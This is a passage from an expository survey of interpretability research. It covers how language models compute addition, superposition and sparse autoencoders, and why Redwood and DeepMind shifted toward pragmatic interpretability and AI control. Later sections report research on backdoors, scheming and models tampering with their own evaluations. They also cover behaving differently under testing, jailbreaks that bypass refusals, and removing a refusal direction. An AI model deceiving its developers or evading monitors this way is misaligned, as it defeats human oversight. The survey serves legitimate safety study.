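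Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add by rotation. On their account, a few attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn these into the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. They suspected that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition network, but they couldn't isolate that step. They therefore have good evidence for the inputs and outputs of the calculation, but not for the step between them, where the Clock and the Pizza differ. They accepted that the Clock might be one of several methods their models use. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models, although Llama3.1-8B was by far the best of the three at addition.

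Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on all four basic operations, and argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics". For example, when Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each slightly raises the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest.

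For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared their activity with a list of simple rules. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons that followed a particular rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed steadily during training, without the late jump seen in grokking.

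The two accounts are more similar than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever the first number is even follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave with period 2. Both teams studied important neurons in GPT-J, so many of the same neurons probably fit both descriptions.

The two accounts conflict over whether anything coordinates the neurons. If the models use a bag of heuristics, each neuron separately adds support for some answers, and the model gives the right answer because it has the most support. If they use the Clock, the neurons jointly compute the position of *a* + *b* on the helix, and later layers read it. At some layers of GPT-J, the nine-part helix for *a* + *b* described the activations at the last position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions, which is hard to explain if the neurons follow unrelated rules. But the helix works less well outside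 addition and subtraction. In multiplication by 1.5, it raised the right answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations. About 45% of the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for each operation were specific to it, so a good account of addition may not extend to the rest of arithmetic.

### Months and weekdays

Calendar questions are closer to the toy task, because months wrap round at 12 and weekdays at 7. They are also the clearest case of researchers using the toy result to decide what to look for. Much work on language models assumed that each feature was a single direction, but the modular addition networks had represented numbers on circles, which need two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) cited the modular addition work and searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for similar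 structures by grouping related features from sparse autoencoders. They found the weekdays and the months in order around circles in both models, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They found few other structures of this kind that they could interpret, and didn't know why.

They then asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
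|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 had the circles but did no better than guessing, so a model can have the representation without being able to use it for addition. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activations for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activations with averages. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in all of the other day's activations. They concluded that these models use the circles to do modular addition.

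In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses ordinary addition instead of the Clock. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. A model using the Clock would turn a 12-month dial from August to February.

The main evidence comes from moving activations between questions. Feucht and colleagues moved the part of the activations that carried the answer to the August question into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across the months questions, these transfers produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never produced a month. They also distinguished 9 from 21, although both mean September. The model combined its two inputs at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues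 could not reliably detect a circle for the resulting month at that position until layers 22 to 25.

The model's mistakes are also evidence against the Clock. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of questions about months correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. Rotation would be no harder in those cases. When the model gave the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum in 63% of their interventions, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

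This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues. The circle carries information about which day or month the question mentions, but at least one model doesn't add by moving around it. The toy result correctly suggested the shape of the representation, but the natural guess about the algorithm was wrong for that model.

Even the circle is less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activations towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activations about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations round the circle towards the next day had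 almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In ordinary text, the activations clustered around seven positions, with empty gaps between them. A model could still use the Clock, since the toy network's circles held only 113 separate numbers. But researchers can't assume that every point on a circle drawn through a model's activations means something.

The study by Feucht and colleagues also bears on the dispute about heuristics, because it shows that neurons that look like separate rules of thumb can work together to compute a remainder. At layer 18, they found 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for ordinary addition and mostly reuses for months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron alone is crude. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one, which Nikankin and colleagues could call a heuristic. But the outputs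 of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right remainder, as on a dial. For four hours after 18:00, for instance, the neurons with period 5 together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

These neurons can also multiply directly, whereas the ReLU neurons in the modular addition network could only approximate multiplication. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons used a separate sum for each input. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons mixed both numbers in both sums, and Feucht and colleagues described the patterns without deriving them from the Clock's identities.

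### How complete the explanations are

None of these studies explains a language model's arithmetic as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained the modular addition network.

| Study | Models | How much the account covers | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL after extra training; some checks on others | 98% to 99% accuracy after removing the waves a layer type should not need | How the model computes the waves for the sum |
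| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J in detail; Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B | Formulas for 1% of GPT-J's neurons keep about 75% of those neurons' performance | How the helices for *a* and *b* become the helix for *a* + *b* |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | The circuit keeps 96% of performance; 91% of its top neurons match a rule | The other neurons, and most of the difference between problems the model gets right and wrong |
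| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Keeping only 28 neurons in one MLP layer leaves addition at 86%, down from 95% | How the model converts 14 to February; probably some neurons for large sums |

The highest figures here measure how well researchers have located the calculation, which is easier than explaining it. For the 96%, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with average values and left the circuit running as before. Someone could do that without knowing what any part of the circuit does. The 86% is similar, and in that case the rest of the model was also running.

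The figure from Kantamneni and Tegmark is the fairest comparison with the toy network, because they replaced the inputs to neurons with formulas. When they kept 1% of GPT-J's neurons and set the rest to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums it had been able to do. Replacing the inputs to the neurons they kept with formulas preserved about three quarters of that performance, or roughly 60% of the sums. In the modular addition network, formulas could replace most of the neurons without causing any wrong answers.

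A good explanation should also help to predict mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that, on average, more of the rules applied to the problems it got wrong. The rules gave the right answer slightly less total support on those problems, but such a small average difference is little help in predicting whether the model will get a particular problem wrong.

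Lindsey and colleagues tried to develop a broader method, one that could trace how a model produces almost any response. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of these features. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

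The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they judged what counted as satisfying themselves and said the rate was hard to measure. Their published examples, including 36 + 59, come from that quarter, and they wrote that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. Each graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the formula for the modular addition network covers every possible input.

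The explanations of addition also apply mostly to short numbers. Zhou and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues all used numbers small enough to fit in a single token. Models that read each digit separately need some further method for combining the digits, as Kantamneni and Tegmark pointed out. *Close enough?* (2026), which investigates errors in multiplication, summarises research on possible methods. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. Other work attributes errors in ten-digit sums to noise in an internal signal for carrying. Studying the modular addition network could not have prepared researchers for this, because addition modulo 113 does not involve carrying.

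## From toy models of superposition to sparse autoencoders in large models

Like the modular addition network, a toy model that researchers at Anthropic published in September 2022 raised hopes of a full account of large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigated when a small network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Until then, superposition had mostly been a plausible guess about why some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

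Researchers learned from the addition network to look for circles in language models. Encouraged by the superposition model, they also built a tool, the sparse autoencoder, and within two years Anthropic and OpenAI had used it on their commercial models. Those uses make it easier to check how much of the superposition result carried over.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network has to squeeze a list of numbers into a shorter list and then restore the original. Elhage and colleagues invented the inputs. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

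*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the shorter list, with *m* numbers. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features out again, and *b* is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the loss

*L* = Σ *I*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>)²

summed over all inputs and features, where the importance *I*<sub>*i*</sub> sets how much an error on feature *i* costs.

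When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If every feature is always present, the network stores only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In each opposite pair, two features share one line, so the network stores only the difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. If the first feature is at 0.7 and the second is absent, the stored number is 0.7. The network then outputs ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.7) = 0 for the second, both correct. If both features are at 0.7, the stored number is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both. But at 80% sparsity, both members of a pair are present in only 4% of inputs.

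In the pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart. Suppose every column of *W* has length 1, the biases are zero, and only the first feature is present, at 1. Going round the pentagon, the readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the two neighbours still read 0.31, as if they were faintly present. The network can remove these false signals by lengthening the columns to 1.2 and setting every bias to −0.45. The readings are then 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, but a feature at 0.5 now reads as 0.28. Trained networks use a slight negative bias, which reduces the false signals but makes weak features read too low.

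The pentagon fails badly when features are active together. If two features that are not neighbours both have a value of 1, and the biases are again zero, the model reconstructs each as 0.19 and the absent feature between them as 0.62. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. At 90% sparsity, inputs with exactly one active feature are about four times as common as inputs with two or more.

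Elhage and colleagues also trained larger versions, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = |*W*<sub>*i*</sub>|² / Σ<sub>*j*</sub>(*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> · *W*<sub>*j*</sub>)²

*W*<sub>*i*</sub> is the column for feature *i*, *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the same column scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, one in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and one at a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. As sparsity rose, the fractions clustered at values that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra, rather than falling smoothly.

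The researchers thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model. They were more confident that superposition itself would appear in real networks, along with a mixture of neurons with one meaning and others with several. They also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and it used superposition when the features were sparse enough. A network can therefore store features that share neurons and also compute with them.

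### The plan to undo superposition

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition for a practical reason. They hoped to rule out deliberate deception by listing every feature in a model, a hope Olah also expressed in his later note. Superposition makes this harder because researchers can no longer list the features by listing the neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed training models without superposition, decoding ordinary models after training, or combining the two approaches. Decoding means finding a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions, in which any given activation is the sum of a few directions. Mathematicians already had methods for this, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning.

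"Toy Models of Superposition" presented decoding as likely to work on its toy models but very difficult on a large language model. The data would be something like a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary of features might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer. Nobody would know in advance how many features to look for.

A further difficulty with nearly all the later evidence is that researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a decoding against. Elhage and colleagues could check any decoding of their toy model because they had chosen its features themselves.

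### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *x* at one place in a model and gives each entry in its dictionary a strength:

*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = ReLU(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the entries' directions *d*<sub>*i*</sub>:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>*i*</sub>

In the version that Anthropic used on a commercial model, training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

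‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) ‖*d*<sub>*i*</sub>‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries, and *λ* sets its weight. Training uses no labeled data and no list of concepts to find. People work out what the entries mean afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose a dictionary already contains the five correct directions, each of length 1, and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. The autoencoder could represent the activation as one unit of the first entry, or as 1.62 units of each of the two neighbouring entries, which add up to the same point. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is *λ* for the first representation and 3.24*λ* for the second, so training favours the true one.

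The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. The loss is lowest when the first entry has strength 1 − *λ*/2 instead of 1, because reducing the strength slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty. Their version keeps the *k* strongest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero.

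### From 512 neurons to commercial models

The first results from language models came in 2023. In *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports independent work with the same method, also motivated by superposition. Although the Anthropic researchers had studied a model with a single layer, they now felt that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

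Researchers did much of that engineering within eight months. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues trained one on a late layer of GPT-4. Many entries in these dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens.

| Model | Entries in dictionary | Dead entries | Working entries |
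|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in this model, but he seems to have included dead ones. Without them the count would be twelve million, about 1% of the billion or more concepts he thought even a small model might contain.

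Many of the working entries were easy to interpret. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to the same concept in several languages, or to both insecure code and abstract discussion of it. Changing an entry's strength could change the model's behaviour in line with the entry's label.

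This part of the toy models' prediction held up, since a layer of a large model does contain a great many readable directions. The evidence is that people could recognise so many of the dictionary's entries and use some of them to steer the model. The dictionary's size is not itself evidence, because an autoencoder with room for 33 million entries will have 33 million entries whatever is in the model.

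However, the labels are less precise than they sound. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, welcomes the result but warns that naming a feature after its strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". Most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the feature also activates, more weakly, on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score on a common automatic test, because the test mostly checks whether a label covers the cases where the feature is active and does little to check whether it excludes the cases where the feature is inactive.

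Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They also said they had no gold standard for judging a dictionary of features, so they used the training loss as an imperfect substitute.

### How much the dictionaries leave out

The Claude dictionaries used fewer than 300 entries for an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, might have been noise that doesn't affect the model's output or information that the model uses.

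Researchers test a sparse autoencoder by running the model with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones and measuring how much worse it predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, their autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure used in earlier studies. That measure compares the damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

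Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the model with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. They preferred to measure the effect by the compute needed to train a model with the same loss, which was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. An account of the whole model would need dictionaries at many points, each with its own errors.

A bigger dictionary helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results that gives the reconstruction error for any dictionary size *n* and any number of active entries *k*. With 32 active entries, it comes to roughly

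error ≈ 1.49 *n*<sup>−0.163</sup> + 0.20

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. The formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million entries and 0.30 for 16 million. To halve the part of the error that depends on size, one would need a dictionary about 70 times larger. The remaining 0.20 doesn't shrink however many entries one adds. It falls to about 0.18 with 128 active entries.

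This floor is an extrapolation, so its exact value is unreliable, but including it made the fit substantially better. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise or structure other than a sum of single directions. The circles that Engels and colleagues found for weekdays and months would be an example of such structure. At a fixed number of active entries, larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding dictionary entries reduced the error more slowly. This was discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the method to ever larger models.

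Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that a dictionary contains the model's own features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct everything with one active entry at a time and explain nothing. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a similar problem with average readability scores. If most entries each responded to one pair of words, while a small group of unreadable entries did all the reconstruction, the average score would still be excellent. They recommend weighting each entry's score by how often the entry is active.

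The most direct check is to test sparse autoencoders in a setting like the original toy model, where researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with synthetic data and found that three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. That is close to the minimum of 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. Real activations may be easier or harder to decode than synthetic ones, and the fourth design did not do so badly, so the result doesn't show that their dictionaries missed more than 90% of Claude's features. But it does show that a sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing more than 90% of the true features.

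No dictionary has decomposed a layer of a large model into all of its features, which was the more ambitious hope. Elhage and colleagues had said this would be hard. Their toy model may also have made the problem look simpler than it is, because its inputs were lists of separate features. It is a hypothesis that a language model's inputs have this structure, and Smith and colleagues doubted whether a crisp set of "true concepts" exists there.

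### Tests on practical tasks

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that was hard without them. In March 2025 they published a test of them on a task that matters for safety, recognising harmful user requests to a chat model.

The researchers chose conditions in which they expected a dictionary to have an advantage. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including one that separates the training examples only by accident. They thought a probe restricted to a few readable dictionary entries would be more likely to pick up the real concept. Their classifiers learnt from about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to get round a model's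 safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the classifiers had not seen.

The baseline, an ordinary linear probe trained on the activations, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 means guessing. Probes that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 entries fit it well and also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

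Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of entries. These scored 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, which were the harder test. So the dictionary left out at least some information about harmful intent.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes more widely in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, under conditions that are hard for ordinary probes: too few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. Dictionary probes won on individual datasets, but adding them to standard methods did not consistently beat standard methods alone. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being fooled several times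 by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They also concluded that reconstruction loss, which most work on new designs tries to improve, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Smith and colleagues cited several other disappointing results. In work by Apollo Research, linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than dictionary probes did. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly on AxBench (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and others, and in a study of removing knowledge from models. Bricken and others at Anthropic did find a small advantage for dictionaries in detecting misuse of biology, apparently because dictionaries could combine evidence from the whole prompt, but Smith and colleagues suspected that a better baseline would close the gap. They decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

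It is debatable how much probing tests show about a dictionary's completeness. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make better probes, because "harmful intent", as dataset labelers understand it, may not correspond to just a few of the model's concepts. Another commenter added that a linear probe is trained on the labels it has to predict, while the dictionary is trained without them. If the model has a concept that matches the human one in 98% of cases, the dictionary could represent that concept perfectly and still predict the labels less accurately than the linear probe.

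These are good objections to using the test to settle whether dictionaries find real features. They are weaker for the safety application, where people do want to detect harmful intent as humans understand it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse results would have been fine, but such a large gap suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. He said that the probing test alone had not changed his mind, and that he was also influenced by failures on other tasks and by how narrow or contrived the few successes seemed.

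### Finding what nobody was looking for

Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone has trained it to find, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might reveal something researchers didn't think to look for. The best evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from such discoveries.

While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues found that one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful dataset consisted entirely of instructions, while the harmless one included all the questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probes' success. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the dictionary, short of reading through the data. Kantamneni and Engels found an entry that tracked whether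 sentences were grammatical. It was about as accurate as the official labels of a well-known dataset, because so many of those labels were wrong.

Here too, simpler methods have caught up. Kantamneni and Engels could find similar flaws by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Marks mentioned two cases from his own work. In one, teams had to find a flaw that researchers had planted in a model, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to the dictionary. In the other, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified the dictionary entries related to gender and removed their influence, without using examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too.

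Marks still thought the second case pointed to something valuable. Although the biographies weren't such a problem, there may be harder ones where nobody can separate the unwanted influence by editing the text or collecting better data. He had never expected a complete dictionary, and regarded sparse autoencoders as a sophisticated way of clustering activations that also reveals something about how the model works. But he came to see that many people had been excited about them as a step towards listing everything in a model, and he thought those people had "a big update to make".

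## Why some researchers turned to partial interpretability for safety

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent roughly a year trying to explain how parts of language models work. It moved away from this detailed reverse-engineering about two years before Smith and colleagues published their tests of sparse autoencoders. Shlegeris and Greenblatt look back on the decision in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. During a week's break in a mechanistic interpretability training camp that Redwood was running in December 2022, Shlegeris grew steadily more doubtful that the research deserved so much of the organisation's effort.

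He and Ryan Greenblatt felt they had not got very far. They also came to think that the papers they were building on overstated how much the field understood, though Greenblatt acknowledges that they may have read those papers carelessly. When they listed the safety problems that might require looking inside a model, they could usually think of an easier approach that didn't involve explaining the model in human terms.

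In early 2023 the researchers looked for problems where access to a model's internals should be an advantage. One was detecting, while a model runs, when an input triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model. They began with elaborate methods and were slow to notice that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also did better in another project, on AI systems that tamper with the measurements people use to judge them. The researchers then turned to AI control, which means safeguards meant to prevent a disaster even if an AI system is working against its developers.

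Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that large networks may not have the kind of structure that reverse-engineering needs. A biologist can think about a cell in terms of proteins, because the parts of a protein are attached to each other and interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris and Greenblatt doubt that networks have an equivalent, and think any description simpler than the raw mathematics of the architecture may lose a lot of information. This conjecture fails for the addition network, which a handful of sines and cosines describe very well, but that network had only one small task and ample capacity to learn it.

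### How much of a model an explanation has to cover

Greenblatt quantified the problem in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue published in December 2023 (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). One way to score an explanation is to turn it into code, run the code in place of the part of the model it describes, and measure how much performance the model keeps. Replacing that part with its average output counts as 0%, and leaving it unchanged counts as 100%.

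Weak models do well on this scale. Much of predicting text is basic syntax, so GPT-2 Small achieves most of GPT-4's performance. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs, would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the figure. If it is about right, an explanation that covers 90% might cover only abilities that nobody was worried about. He thought explanations of large models would need to cover about 99%.

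Existing explanations of language models fell far short of this. The Redwood side guessed that code for strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of what an induction head contributes. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to copy words from earlier in the text. Researchers he had mentored found that this behaviour, loosely defined, accounted for 77% of the head's contribution. A more specific explanation accounted for only 30% to 40%.

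Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but he wasn't convinced that researchers need 99%. He suggested that GPT-4 might be better mainly because it gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, and researchers could study those directly. If he came to believe the 99% bar was necessary, he said, he would be notably less optimistic about the field, because he expected models to be full of dull rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways.

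Even explaining 100% of a model might not be enough to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The sceptics imagined translating a whole model into a program with readable variables. The program would be enormous, and parts that each looked harmless might still add up to scheming. The sceptics thought interpretability might be much better at showing that a model is deceptive than at showing that it isn't, since it could help researchers find an input that makes the model misbehave openly.

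The dialogue ended with ideas for projects, including explaining why a model refuses a request. One of the sceptics said he would be shocked if any of the projects Nanda was giving his students succeeded by his definition. Nanda's team was later involved in a paper reporting that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, and that removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests. The finding explains little about how a model recognises a harmful request, so it would not meet the 99% standard, but it gave a clear prediction that others could test.

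### Nanda changes his mind

Nanda had given up on fully understanding large models by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he had moved "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism".

He named his own work on modular addition as a paper that had particularly inspired him. He had found an unexpectedly beautiful algorithm by examining the model's weights, which led him to think that researchers might be able to understand everything important in a model. In his earlier 2023 interview with Filan, he had instead traced his hopes to image circuits and induction heads. His later account is the most direct evidence that the addition result encouraged someone to expect success with larger models, but it describes the result's effect only on the researcher who found it.

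Nanda still thought researchers had been right to test how far the ambitious approach could go. He had once seen a low chance that mechanistic interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium-sized one. He no longer expected researchers to understand enough of a model that the rest would be too small to hide deception. He didn't think any other method could rule out deception either, and compared doing so to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

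The uses Nanda had in mind don't require that assurance. For example, probes are cheap enough for developers to run on every conversation, whereas a more expensive monitor could double what Google spends on running Gemini. In his team's tests, jailbreaks got models to help with harmful requests, but the models still represented those requests as harmful. The jailbreaks only kept that information from triggering a refusal, so a probe placed earlier in the model could catch them. Nanda warned against reading too much into the accuracy figures, since hardly anyone had yet had a chance to try fooling these probes.

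Nanda was also impressed by a project on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Researchers found a strategic idea that the program used and that leading grandmasters, including former world champions, did not know. They then taught it to the grandmasters with a set of chess problems, without having to explain the whole network first. Nanda knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge in this way, and he thought chess was easier than most subjects.

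### The Google DeepMind team's reasons

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the previous year, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress.

Several obstacles had persisted. Superposition can spread features across layers as well as neurons. The error that sparse autoencoders leave isn't just noise, because larger dictionaries keep capturing new concepts from it. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the missing part did. Some researchers build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become efficient enough for frontier models.

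The behaviour that people worry about had also changed. The addition network took three tokens and gave one answer, while a current model may reason at length, call other software, read the results and continue. It chooses each word partly at random, and that word becomes part of its next input. Many interpretability methods trace how a network gets from one input to one output, and they often fail over thousands of such steps.

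More capable models also gave researchers better things to study. People had predicted for years that AI systems would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 nobody had seen more than minor cases. Researchers had also become better at making model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

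How much these reasons matter depends on a researcher's goals and timeline. Google DeepMind's team wants above all to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives extra weight to the possibility that only two to five years remain. A scientist who mainly wants to know how networks work, or who expects to have several decades, could accept all the team's evidence and still choose a different approach.

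Redwood and the DeepMind team also didn't reach their conclusions independently. Nanda had debated the question with Shlegeris and Greenblatt in 2023, and the DeepMind team thanks both of them in its post for making many of its points earlier. The fact that both groups changed course is therefore weaker evidence than if neither had heard the other's arguments. The DeepMind team also had its own reasons, particularly its year of work on sparse autoencoders.

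### Proxy tasks and the place of toy models

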